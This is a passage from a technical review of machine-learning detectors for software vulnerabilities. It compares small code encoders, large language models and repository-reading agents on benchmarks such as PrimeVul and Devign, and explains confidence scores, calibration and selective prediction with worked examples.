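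Weissberg and colleagues also tested whether the models use similar information, since similar scores alone do not prove this. When they added the metrics to the vectors that each language model passes to its classification layer, F1 changed by less than 0.0014 on average. The metrics therefore seem to contain little useful information that the vectors lack.

They also compared each function with its versions from the previous and next commits. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variance in how UniXcoder's predictions changed, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul. The figure was close to zero for two models with about 7 billion parameters, but neither had a higher F1 than the metrics.

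Weissberg and colleagues interpret the results for the smaller models as evidence of a causal effect. That is plausible, but an edit that adds a variable also adds text and may change what the function does, so something other than the metrics might have changed the prediction. Bian and colleagues' experiment with added comments is stronger causal evidence because it leaves the working code untouched.

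A model that relies on surface features can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. *UntrustVul* (2025) describes a function, `vrrp_print_data`, that opens a file without making sure the path can't redirect it to a different file. LineVul correctly labelled the function vulnerable, but the first line, which contains only the function's name and parameters, contributed more to the prediction than the line with the flaw.

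### How often ordinary edits change a prediction

The rewriting experiments are strong evidence that the encoders rely on surface features, which programmers can change without adding or removing a flaw. Researchers have often found the same in other models. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites six studies in which harmless changes, such as renaming, reordering or reformatting, worsened performance.

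It is much less clear how often this causes errors in ordinary code. Researchers choose which rewrites to test and usually apply them wherever they can, whereas programmers make some kinds of edits often and others rarely. Risse and Böhme used a simple statistical model of code to check whether their rewrites looked natural. Nearly all were at least as predictable as the original functions, and the exception was random parameter names. But this does not show that programmers often make the same changes.

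How much performance falls depends heavily on the kind of rewrite, and also on the model. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* applied four kinds of rewrite to conditions and loops, turning 23,144 functions into 48,182 new versions. Performance fell by an average of 15.8% with the most harmful kind and 1.3% with the least harmful. UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. These averages may give long functions too much weight, because each place where a rewrite was possible produced a separate test function.

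Teams can easily prevent some of these errors by formatting new code the same way as the training data. In the same study, PDBERT's performance fell by about 6.9% when the test code lacked the line breaks present in training.

Counting how often a model's label changes between real commits that don't change a program's behaviour would give a better estimate. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with current AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. They found that the agents' success at finding the same flaw varied considerably between neighbouring versions of a project.

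## Whether larger models do better

Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, at least 24 times as many as CodeBERT has, have been no more accurate than the encoders when researchers fine-tuned both on the same data. The best systems built on large language models do better on PrimeVul's pairs, but they still fail on about 60% or more of them. The encoders' small size therefore explains only part of their weakness. Noisy training data and the lack of context around each function probably explain much of the rest.

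### Fine-tuning models with billions of parameters

Rathnasuriya and Yang fine-tuned four larger code models on the same Devign and CodeChef training sets as the encoders:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on Devign | Accuracy on CodeChef |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three encoders | 125 million | 62.0–64.3% | 82.2–85.4% |
| StarCoder | 3 billion | 59.7% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | 59.6% | 79.8% |
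| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 61.5% | 77.9% |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 62.5% | 77.9% |

On Devign, CodeLlama labelled 15 more functions correctly than RoBERTa, a difference well within the margin of error. On CodeChef, even the best of the larger models was 2.4 points behind RoBERTa, the weakest encoder. With 6,764 test programs, the margin of error is about one point, so this gap is probably real.

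The published F1 scores on Devign make the larger models look worse than they are, because only the encoders' scores seem to be averaged over both labels. CodeLlama found 686 of the 1,255 vulnerable functions and raised 455 false alarms, while the CodeBERT model in the first section's table found 600 and raised 363. CodeLlama flagged more functions but distinguished vulnerable from non-vulnerable ones only about as well as CodeBERT did.

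The training method may have held the larger models back. Rathnasuriya and Yang say only that they followed "standard practices" in training, but their server had two graphics cards with 20 GB of memory each. Updating every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model normally takes more than 50 GB, so they probably trained only a small set of added weights. The larger models are also decoders, which are designed to generate text. Each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so the vector for an array access cannot reflect a check that comes later.

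Larger models did no better than CodeBERT on PrimeVul, even with more data and better hardware. Ding and colleagues trained on 184,427 functions, over eight times as many as in Devign's training set, using GPUs with 80 GB of memory. The 7-billion-parameter models StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5 had F1 scores of 0.18 and 0.20, against CodeBERT's 0.21. StarCoder2 got 13 pairs right and reversed 7, CodeGen2.5 got 17 right and reversed 11, and CodeBERT got 10 right and reversed 4, so each model got six more pairs right than it reversed. However, only 5,574 of the training functions were vulnerable, little more than half as many as in Devign's training set.

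On Big-Vul, the same two models did beat CodeBERT, with F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.67 against 0.63. Perhaps their extra capacity mainly helped them learn Big-Vul's duplicates and labelling errors, which would not help on PrimeVul.

Changing what the models train on may help more than adding parameters. A flaw often occupies a few lines of a long function, so most of the text has little to do with the label. In *Learning to Focus*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a small encoder to pick out lines like those that past fixes had changed. They then fine-tuned language models on these lines and the code connected to them, and report an average relative F1 improvement of 164% on real-world benchmarks, though relative gains can be large when the starting score is low. *MiST* (2026) reports that further training on cybersecurity material improved Qwen models' results on PrimeVul pairs, even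 before fine-tuning on the task.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2024

Ding and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models on PrimeVul's 564 test pairs. They list both models as having over 100 billion parameters. They gave the models two worked examples or asked them to reason step by step. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

| Model and method | Right | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
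| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.7% | 2.7% | 13.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 6.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.1% | 1.8% | 71.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 12.9% | 8.3% | 54.3% | 24.5% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 24.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% |

GPT-4 could tell a few vulnerable functions from their fixes. With reasoning, it got 73 pairs right and reversed 47, a split that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. By this comparison of right and reversed pairs, used earlier for CodeBERT, Ding and colleagues were slightly too harsh in concluding that GPT-4 could not outperform random guessing.

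Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 worse. Its training set had three clean functions for every vulnerable one, and the model learned to call nearly everything clean.

### The best results on the same pairs in 2026

Newer models do not always do better. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven of them one function at a time and asked whether it was vulnerable. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Grok 4.3 got 18% right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% and GPT-5.2 got 8%. Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, got 17%.

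Qwen3-8B's score partly reflects luck. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs from several sources, it got 20.7% right and reversed 11.2%. Opus 4.8 got 17.7% right and reversed 1.9%, so it was better at telling the two versions in a pair apart. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of these pairs.

Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. The best, with 27 billion, matched Grok 4.3. For 37 of all 68 models, the difference between right and reversed pairs could be due to chance. Seven models with extra security training were among the weaker ones, which tempers the positive result in *MiST*.

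Some detectors add knowledge to the prompt. Vul-RAG, for example, has a language model summarise the function, searches a database of past vulnerabilities for similar cases, and checks whether the function has the same cause of vulnerability but lacks the fix. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) ran five such systems with 22 open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination, Vul-RAG with a 14-billion-parameter model, got 22% of PrimeVul pairs right, while the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model got 16%. Pair accuracy reached only 51% in a test that supplied ideal knowledge, so better search would not be enough.

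One of the five systems comes from *VulTriage* (2026), which also adds facts about the function's control and data flow. The paper reports a score of 34% with GPT-4o, but Kaniewski and colleagues got at most 21% with open models. Lbath and Amini (*REVA*, 2026) could not replicate the GPT-4o result and got 26% with the newer GLM-5.3-Flash.

Better instructions have produced the largest gains so far. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to repeatedly rewrite the program that instructs the detector and reads its answer, based on feedback from 202 pairs not used in the test. The detector still received only the function. On 430 PrimeVul pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25.8 points and reached 2.9 times its original score, which implies about 39% right. Claude Opus 5 gained 14.7 points, to about 36%, using instructions developed with Opus 4.6. Random flagging would get at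 most about 25% right, so these models must be using real differences between the two versions in each pair.

The gain was smaller with GPT-4o, which rose from 74 to 103 of 435 pairs. Its published recall and false-positive rate imply that it also reversed 61 pairs. The models may also have seen some of the fixes in training. Ceka and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because GPT-4o's training data ends before PrimeVul's release. But the vulnerabilities date from 2008 to 2022, so GPT-4o could have learned about them from other sources.

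Lbath and Amini trained a small classifier, with 0.57 million parameters, on the vectors that the language model computes for the function's tokens, instead of using the model's answer. This is close to how researchers use CodeBERT, except that the language model's weights stay fixed. The table compares the results where both right and reversed pairs are available. Accuracy is over single functions, half of which are vulnerable.

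| Detector | Right | Reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, trained on PrimeVul | 1.8% | 0.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 12.9% | 8.3% | 52.3% |
| Ceka and colleagues, GPT-4o | 23.7% | 14.0% | 54.8% |
| *VulTriage*, GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.0% | 7.6% | 59.2% |
| Lbath and Amini, GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.3% | 2.3% | 60.0% |

The first two rows come from the older set of 564 pairs and the others from a newer set of 435. The comparison is also a little unfair to CodeBERT, which trained on data with few vulnerable functions. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT scored 52.6% and 53.7% on PrimeVul in the BenchVul study described earlier, which used balanced training and test sets. Larger models therefore do seem to have more useful information about vulnerabilities, worth perhaps six or seven points of accuracy, but their own answers often don't reflect it. When Lbath and Amini asked the models for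 a yes or no with the same prompt, accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower than with the classifier.

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 64.4% of pairs, but its system first receives both versions of the function, the description of the vulnerability and the developer's commit message. The system uses these to write a specification that the fixed version meets and the vulnerable one violates, then checks each version against it. The figure therefore doesn't measure detection in new code, where the fix would not be available.

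Wang and Huang also found evidence that some labels depend on which vulnerability they refer to. PrimeVul contains two identical copies of the function `gen_assignment()` from the mruby project. One is labeled "clean" because it fixes one vulnerability, and the other is labeled "vulnerable" because it still contains another. A classifier of any size that receives only the code cannot match both labels.

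### Agents that read the repository

An agent can look up the callers and type definitions that a single function leaves out. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a system that works in four steps:

1. One agent lists suspicious lines in the function, assuming that all outside data is dangerous.
2. A second agent traces the variables on those lines through other functions and files.
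3. A third agent argues for and against the existence of a vulnerability, using only the traced code.
4. A fourth agent checks the argument and can reject unsupported claims.

The system got 122 of 435 PrimeVul pairs right (28%), compared with 96 for the best earlier system in the study. That is less than one might expect, given that Risse and colleagues could not confirm any flaw from the function alone. Likewise, when Lbath and Amini removed the repository context from their prompt, accuracy fell by only about a point, which could be chance.

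PrimeVul may be part of the reason, since it favours small, local fixes and the two versions of each function have the same callers. Context could matter more for deciding whether an arbitrary function in a project is dangerous.

### Agents that run the code

Fang and colleagues' agents read code without running it. An agent that can run the program can try to prove a flaw is real. For the earlier `read_sample` function, it could compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it accesses memory it should not. It could then search for an input file that makes the program call `read_sample` with an index beyond the end of the array. If the sanitizer reports an invalid read, anyone can repeat the run and confirm the flaw. Running the program on the same file after a fix shows whether the fix works.

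The crash demonstrates a flaw even if the agent is generally unreliable, as long as it comes from an input the real program accepts. Calling `read_sample` directly with a bad index would show only that a caller could misuse it. A classifier's 77% probability of "vulnerable" is much weaker evidence than the crash, because a reviewer still has to find out whether the function has a flaw.

Running code can also improve the labels in a dataset. Of the 5,705 pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's full collection, 1,541 involve vulnerabilities that someone has reproduced by running the code. The other labels rely on commits.

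Results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how different the two tasks are. According to Ceka and colleagues, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the model had discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities. Two months later, the security company ZeroPath found that it did poorly at telling PrimeVul's vulnerable functions from their fixes. Ceka and colleagues also describe an October 2026 report by the security company Wiz that AI-assisted research had uncovered a 14-year-old memory flaw in PHP, which let attackers run their own code on web servers without logging in. Such discoveries are strong evidence that AI systems can find serious flaws, but they do not show how many flaws the systems miss, so they cannot be compared with a classifier's recall.

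### What small encoders still offer

Small encoders are cheap to run. Lbath and Amini measured the cost of three larger detectors, all using GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Detector | Median time per function | Cost per 1,000 functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lbath and Amini's classifier | 1.3 seconds | $1.30 | 60.0% |
| VulTriage | 6 minutes | $13.30 | 59.2% |
| VulAgent, whose agents propose and check hypotheses | 58 minutes | $97.80 | 52.8% |

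The times for the two slower systems are somewhat too high because many requests ran at once. Fang and colleagues' system costs about $90 per 1,000 samples.

The comparison doesn't include an encoder, but model size gives a rough idea of the difference in compute and memory. A 7-billion-parameter model does about 56 times as much arithmetic per token as CodeBERT. Its weights take up about 14 GB at two bytes each, compared with 0.25 GB for CodeBERT, which can run on an ordinary laptop. CodeBERT also processes at most 512 tokens per function, while Lbath and Amini's prompts average over 3,000.

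A team could use an encoder to choose which functions an agent should examine. On PrimeVul's test set, CodeBERT flagged about 330 of the 25,911 functions. At nine cents each, an agent could check those for about $30, compared with $2,300 for the whole set. But the agent would not examine the 588 vulnerable functions that CodeBERT missed. Lowering CodeBERT's threshold would catch more of them, but the agent would also have to check many more clean functions.

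Running a model locally also keeps private code in-house and prevents a provider from changing or withdrawing the model. Open language models have the same advantages but need more hardware.

Finally, an encoder gives a probability for every label in a single pass and its inner vectors can be inspected, whereas commercial language models often return only text. Even when the probability of a "yes" is available, it may be uninformative. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared this probability for the two versions in each pair, using six open models. The vulnerable version had the higher probability in only 45–55% of pairs, about the same as guessing.

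## How confidence is scored, and what the scores can show

A team can treat a classifier's confidence as a probability, which works if labels with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. It can instead use the confidence only to decide which labels to check first, which works if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, treat these as separate problems, because a score can work well for one use and badly for the other. For example, a model that gave 99% confidence to every right label and 98% to every wrong one would rank them perfectly, but if half of its labels were wrong, its confidence would be far above its 50% accuracy.

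### Scores from a single prediction

Let p₁ be the highest of the K label probabilities, p₂ the second highest, and so on. Four common scores use only these numbers:

| Score | Formula | Sign of a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | p₁ | High |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂ | High |
| Ratio | p₂ / p₁ | Low |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | Low |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the labels. It is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K labels have equal shares.

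With two labels, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so all four scores depend on p₁ alone. The margin is 2p₁ − 1, which rises with p₁, and the ratio is 1/p₁ − 1, which falls as p₁ rises. Entropy also falls, because its slope, ln((1 − p₁)/p₁), is negative whenever p₁ is above 0.5. If we reverse the ratio and entropy so that high means confident, all four scores rank the Devign functions in exactly the same order. Any measure that depends only on the order, such as the AUC, is therefore identical for all four. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024), which uses such scores to choose training examples, notes the same equivalence for three of them and implements only one. If a study reports different AUCs for these scores on a two-label task, the cause must be something like rounding, ties or a programming error.

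With the four CodeChef labels, the scores can disagree. Here are three invented programs:

| Program | Probabilities | Margin | Ratio | Entropy | p₁ after temperature scaling, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.45, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 1.29 | 0.34 |

Maximum probability puts the programs in the order A, B, C. The margin and ratio put B last, because its top two labels are almost level. Entropy puts B first, because the model has practically ruled out the other two. None of these orders is right in general, so on CodeChef it is worth testing which score best separates right labels from wrong ones. (The last column matters later, when the probabilities are rescaled.)

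### Scores from repeated predictions

A single set of probabilities cannot show whether a slightly different model would have disagreed. Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap way to find out. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, to reduce overfitting, and programs normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the same input through the network T times and average the results:

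p̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ pₖ⁽ᵗ⁾

They show that this approximates averaging over many plausible sets of weights. A single set can give a probability near 1 for an input far from any training example, even when other plausible sets would give a very different probability.

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five by default, each on the whole training set but from different random weights, and average their probabilities in the same way. Fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT would start from the same pre-trained weights and differ only in the starting weights of the small classification layer and the random choices made in training, so they would probably disagree less than networks trained from scratch. Five copies also take five times as much fine-tuning,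 whereas dropout needs no extra training.

The average p̄ can go into any of the four formulas above. Other scores measure the disagreement directly. Rathnasuriya and Yang use the share of runs that vote for the winning label, the variance of the probabilities, and a measure known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement):

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

where H is the entropy. Suppose every run gives the `strcpy` wrapper from the first section a probability of 0.5. The average has an entropy of 0.69, and so does each run, so BALD is zero. Now take a function that calls an unfamiliar memory allocator, and suppose half of the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is again 0.5, but each run has an entropy of only 0.33, so BALD is 0.37. It has picked up the epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training examples could reduce.

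That makes BALD useful for choosing what to label next, but on its own it is a poor guide to errors. The classifier has an even chance of being wrong about the `strcpy` wrapper, but BALD scores that prediction as one of the safest possible.

Measuring confidence by the variance across repeated predictions is not always better than using the maximum probability. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs, using Monte Carlo dropout to produce the repeated predictions. The results were nearly identical on two small datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger one, the 60% of predictions with the highest maximum probability had an error rate of 10%, while the 60% with the lowest dropout variance had an error rate of more than 20%.

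### Measuring calibration on ten predictions

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c, a share c of the predictions made at that level are right. A finite test set rarely contains many predictions at exactly the same level, so researchers group similar ones into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is then the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

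ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The table applies this to ten invented predictions on a two-label task, of which six are right.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.98 right, 0.96 wrong | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.88 right, 0.84 right | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.78 right, 0.74 wrong | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
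| 0.6–0.7 | 0.68 right, 0.64 wrong | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.56 right, 0.52 wrong | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.2 × (0.47 + 0.14 + 0.26 + 0.16 + 0.04), or 0.214. The largest gap, 0.47, is the maximum calibration error.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If each bin is 0.2 wide instead of 0.1, the two most confident pairs share a bin, and the overconfidence of one partly cancels the underconfidence of the other. The ECE then falls to 0.158, even though the predictions are the same.

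A score with a low ECE can also be useless for deciding which labels to check. If the model gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, because six of the ten are right, but no prediction would stand out as more likely to be wrong.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one:

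Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the ten predictions is 0.253, where lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.6 would get 0.240, so it beats the original confidences here too. The single wrong label at 0.96 contributes over a third of the original total. This formula, which Rathnasuriya and Yang use, considers only the predicted label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compare the probability of every label with the truth and average over labels. The two versions agree when there are two labels but not when there are four, as in CodeChef, so Brier scores on CodeChef are comparable only between studies that use the same version.

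Both measures assume that the score is meant as a probability. Suppose a two-label classifier is right on exactly 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. For those predictions, the maximum probability has no calibration error. The margin is 0.6, which is 20 points too low when read as a probability, and one minus the entropy (with base-2 logarithms) is 0.28, which is 52 points too low. Rathnasuriya and Yang enter such scores into the ECE formula, so a high ECE for entropy may reflect only entropy's scale.

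### Measuring the ranking

For confidence scores, the AUC compares right labels with wrong ones instead of defective code with clean code:

AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

The ten predictions form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong label. The right label has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.67.

Selective prediction uses the same ranking to decide which predictions to keep. At 50% coverage, the system keeps the five most confident predictions (0.98, 0.96, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.78). Four of these are right, so accuracy is 80%, up from 60% on all ten.

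The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) averages this accuracy over every possible coverage:

AUARC = (1/n) Σₖ (accuracy of the k most confident predictions)

The average for the ten predictions is 0.70. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) points out that the average of the matching error curve estimates the result for someone who picks the coverage at random. The same is true of this average, though few teams would pick coverage that way.

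Studies also differ in how they handle the ends of the curve. *CUSP* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and stops when one prediction is left, which gives an area of 0.62 here. *PredictaBoard* (2025) extends the curve to 100% accuracy at 100% rejection, which would give 0.72. With n test inputs, each convention changes the area by at most about 1/n, so the choice makes no practical difference when there are thousands of inputs.

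The weight that AUARC gives to the most confident errors is a bigger problem. An error at the very top of the ranking lowers the accuracy at every coverage, and drastically at low coverage. On Devign's test set of 2,732 functions, that error lowers AUARC about 12 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, give an example in which a few confident errors, on photographs with ambiguous or wrong labels, gave a better area under the curve to a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Devign has many wrong labels, so some of the "errors" that lower a code model's AUARC most may be correct predictions.

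Traub and colleagues propose averaging a different quantity, the share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong label. For accuracy a, the average comes to

(1 − AUC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

which is 0.16 for the ten predictions. Random rejection would give 0.20 and perfect rejection 0.08. An error at the top of the ranking now costs only twice as much as one in the middle.

### The lowest and highest AUARC to expect

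AUARC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as its confidence scores, so a value such as 0.87 means little by itself.

If the system rejects predictions at random, the expected accuracy of those it keeps equals its overall accuracy, a, at every coverage, so the expected AUARC is also a.

If the system rejects perfectly, it discards every wrong label before any right one. As long as the coverage c is no higher than a, it keeps only right labels and its accuracy is 1. Above that, it still has all the right labels but must also keep some wrong ones, so its accuracy is a/c. The area is

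AUARC = ∫₀ᵃ 1 dc + ∫ₐ¹ (a/c) dc = a + a ln(1/a)

Geifman and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for error rates. It holds for large test sets, but for the ten predictions it gives 0.91 instead of the exact maximum of 0.89.

These are the reference points for CodeBERT's 2026 accuracies on the two benchmarks:

| Dataset | Accuracy = random rejection | Perfect rejection | Distance between them |
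|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 0.633 | 0.922 | 0.289 |
| CodeChef | 0.844 | 0.987 | 0.143 |

An AUARC of 0.87 on CodeChef would be less than a fifth of the way from random to perfect rejection, while a lower AUARC of 0.78 on Devign would be about halfway. If a score tends to give wrong labels higher confidence than correct ones, its AUARC can fall below a, the value for random rejection.

### Three ways to recalibrate

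A calibrator is a small function that converts a model's scores into better probabilities. A team fits it on validation data after training, without changing the model.

**Temperature scaling** divides all the label scores z by one positive number T before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, the 77% confidence that `read_sample` is vulnerable becomes 65%. The fitting procedure chooses the T with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the validation set. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that there is exactly one best T, as long as the model gets at least one validation example wrong. If it gets none wrong, fitting pushes T towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. This is a real risk when the validation set is very small.

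Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found this single number surprisingly effective. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it reduced one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also found a likely reason for the overconfidence. Late in training, the network was still learning to label more test images correctly, but its loss on the test set was rising because the probabilities it assigned were getting worse.

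Rathnasuriya and Yang divide the confidence score by T and call this temperature scaling, but the standard method divides the label scores that go into the softmax. Their version lowers confidences of 0.5 and 0.95 by the same proportion, so it works poorly for a model that is right half the time at 0.5 and overconfident only near 1. With two labels, it can also turn a confidence of 0.8 into 0.4, even though the predicted label's probability can't be below 0.5.

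**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve with two parameters, q = σ(as + b), where σ is the sigmoid function and s is the score. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, s is the confidence in the predicted label, so the calibrator changes only that confidence. If s is instead the score for "vulnerable", b can move the boundary between the labels. With a = 1 and b = −1, for example, a 60% probability of "vulnerable" becomes 36%, and the prediction changes to "clean".

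**Isotonic regression** assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, in practice by merging neighbouring predictions whenever a more confident group has a lower accuracy than a less confident one. On the ten predictions it produces four steps:

| Original confidence | Right | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
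| 0.98 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.96 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.56, 0.64, 0.68, 0.74 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.52 | 0 of 1 | 0.00 |

The ECE is now zero, but only because the method was fitted and tested on the same ten outcomes. A confidence of 1.00 based on one prediction would probably be too high for new code.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing calibrator f keeps predictions in the same order of confidence, since cᵢ > cⱼ exactly when f(cᵢ) > f(cⱼ). The k most confident predictions are therefore the same before and after recalibration. At any fixed coverage the system accepts the same labels, including the same wrong ones, and its AUC and AUARC cannot change, although ECE and the Brier score can improve a great deal. Rathnasuriya and Yang make this argument for code models, and it applies to Platt scaling of the confidence (if a is positive) and to their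 version of temperature scaling.

Ordinary temperature scaling needs a little more care because it acts on the label scores. With two labels, if g is the gap between the higher score and the lower one, the confidence is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

With two labels, a larger gap between the scores gives a higher confidence at any T, so temperature doesn't change the order of the predictions. With four labels, p₁ also depends on the scores of the third and fourth labels, so T can change the order. In the table of three programs, A has a higher maximum probability than B before scaling (0.55 against 0.50) but a lower one at T = 2 (0.39 against 0.46). The ratio p₂/p₁ is an exception. It equals exp(−(z₁ − z₂)/T) for any number of labels, so temperature never changes how it ranks predictions.

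Temperature scaling a two-label model can change how many predictions pass a fixed confidence threshold, but it doesn't change which ones are accepted at a fixed coverage, because their ranking stays the same. If a team accepts labels with at least 90% confidence and then applies T = 2, only predictions with an original confidence of about 98.8% or more still pass, so the system accepts fewer predictions. The team has to choose the threshold again after every recalibration.

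Isotonic regression never reverses the order of predictions, but its steps create ties, which Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. In the ten-prediction example, four predictions now share a confidence of 0.75. At 30% coverage, the system keeps the prediction at 1.00 and any two of those four. Accuracy on the three it keeps is 100% if they exclude the one incorrect prediction in the tied group and 67% if they include it. Two programs that break ties differently could therefore report different results for the same model. Ranking by the original score and using the isotonic value only as a probability solves the problem.

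### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

A team that wants at most, say, 5% of the accepted labels to be wrong can sort the validation predictions by confidence, calculate the error rate above each possible threshold, and choose the threshold that meets the target with the highest coverage. It can then check the result once on separate test data.

The trouble is that the chosen threshold may have met the target by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed error rate with an upper limit. If e of m accepted validation predictions are wrong, the limit b is the solution of

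Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

The left side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds the limit with probability at most δ.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To show an error rate below 5% with δ = 0.05, a team needs 59 accepted predictions, all correct. Trying several thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv's search divides δ by the number of steps, which is 12 for a validation set of 2,732 functions. The requirement then rises to 107 predictions.

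They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a 93.5% accurate network. For a target error rate of 2% and δ = 0.001, the system answered on 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, the error rate was 4.5% on the data used to choose the threshold and 4.9% on the test data, so the safety margin was needed.

The method works with any confidence score, but a bad score leads to low coverage. On Devign, the method could guarantee agreement only with the dataset's labels, which are unreliable.

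### Why unfamiliar code voids the guarantee

The proof assumes that validation examples and future inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. This holds reasonably well for a random split of Devign, but not for code from a new project.

A change in the share of vulnerable functions is enough to break the guarantee, for the same reason that it lowers precision. Suppose that, at some confidence threshold, a classifier flags 20% of vulnerable functions and 1.9% of clean ones. About 10% of its warnings are wrong on a validation set where 46% of functions are vulnerable, but about 75% are wrong in a project where only 3% are.

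When the content of the inputs changes as well, confidence can become misleading. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to choose the most plausible continuation of a described situation. On familiar data it was 82% accurate with an ECE of 1.8%. On a harder dataset for the same task, its accuracy fell to 42% and its ECE rose to 11.9%. Temperature scaling fitted on the familiar data reduced that ECE only to 11.2%. The best temperature was 1.10 for the familiar data and 2.77 for the new data, and finding the second value requires labelled examples of the new kind.

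Desai and Durrett had more success with label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct label 90% of the probability instead of all of it. ECE fell to 2.1% on the harder dataset but rose to 8.8% on the familiar data. The smoothed model was less confident on both, which better matched its lower accuracy on the harder dataset.

Conformal prediction, which the section on comparing new code with past code explains, rests on a similar assumption about validation data and new inputs.

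### Counting vulnerable functions accepted as safe

An overall error rate treats all mistakes alike. In security, a false warning costs a reviewer some time, while a vulnerable function that the system accepts as clean may reach users. Suppose the system in the last example also accepts confident "clean" labels and defers everything else to a person. These invented counts are for 1,000 functions, 30 of them vulnerable:

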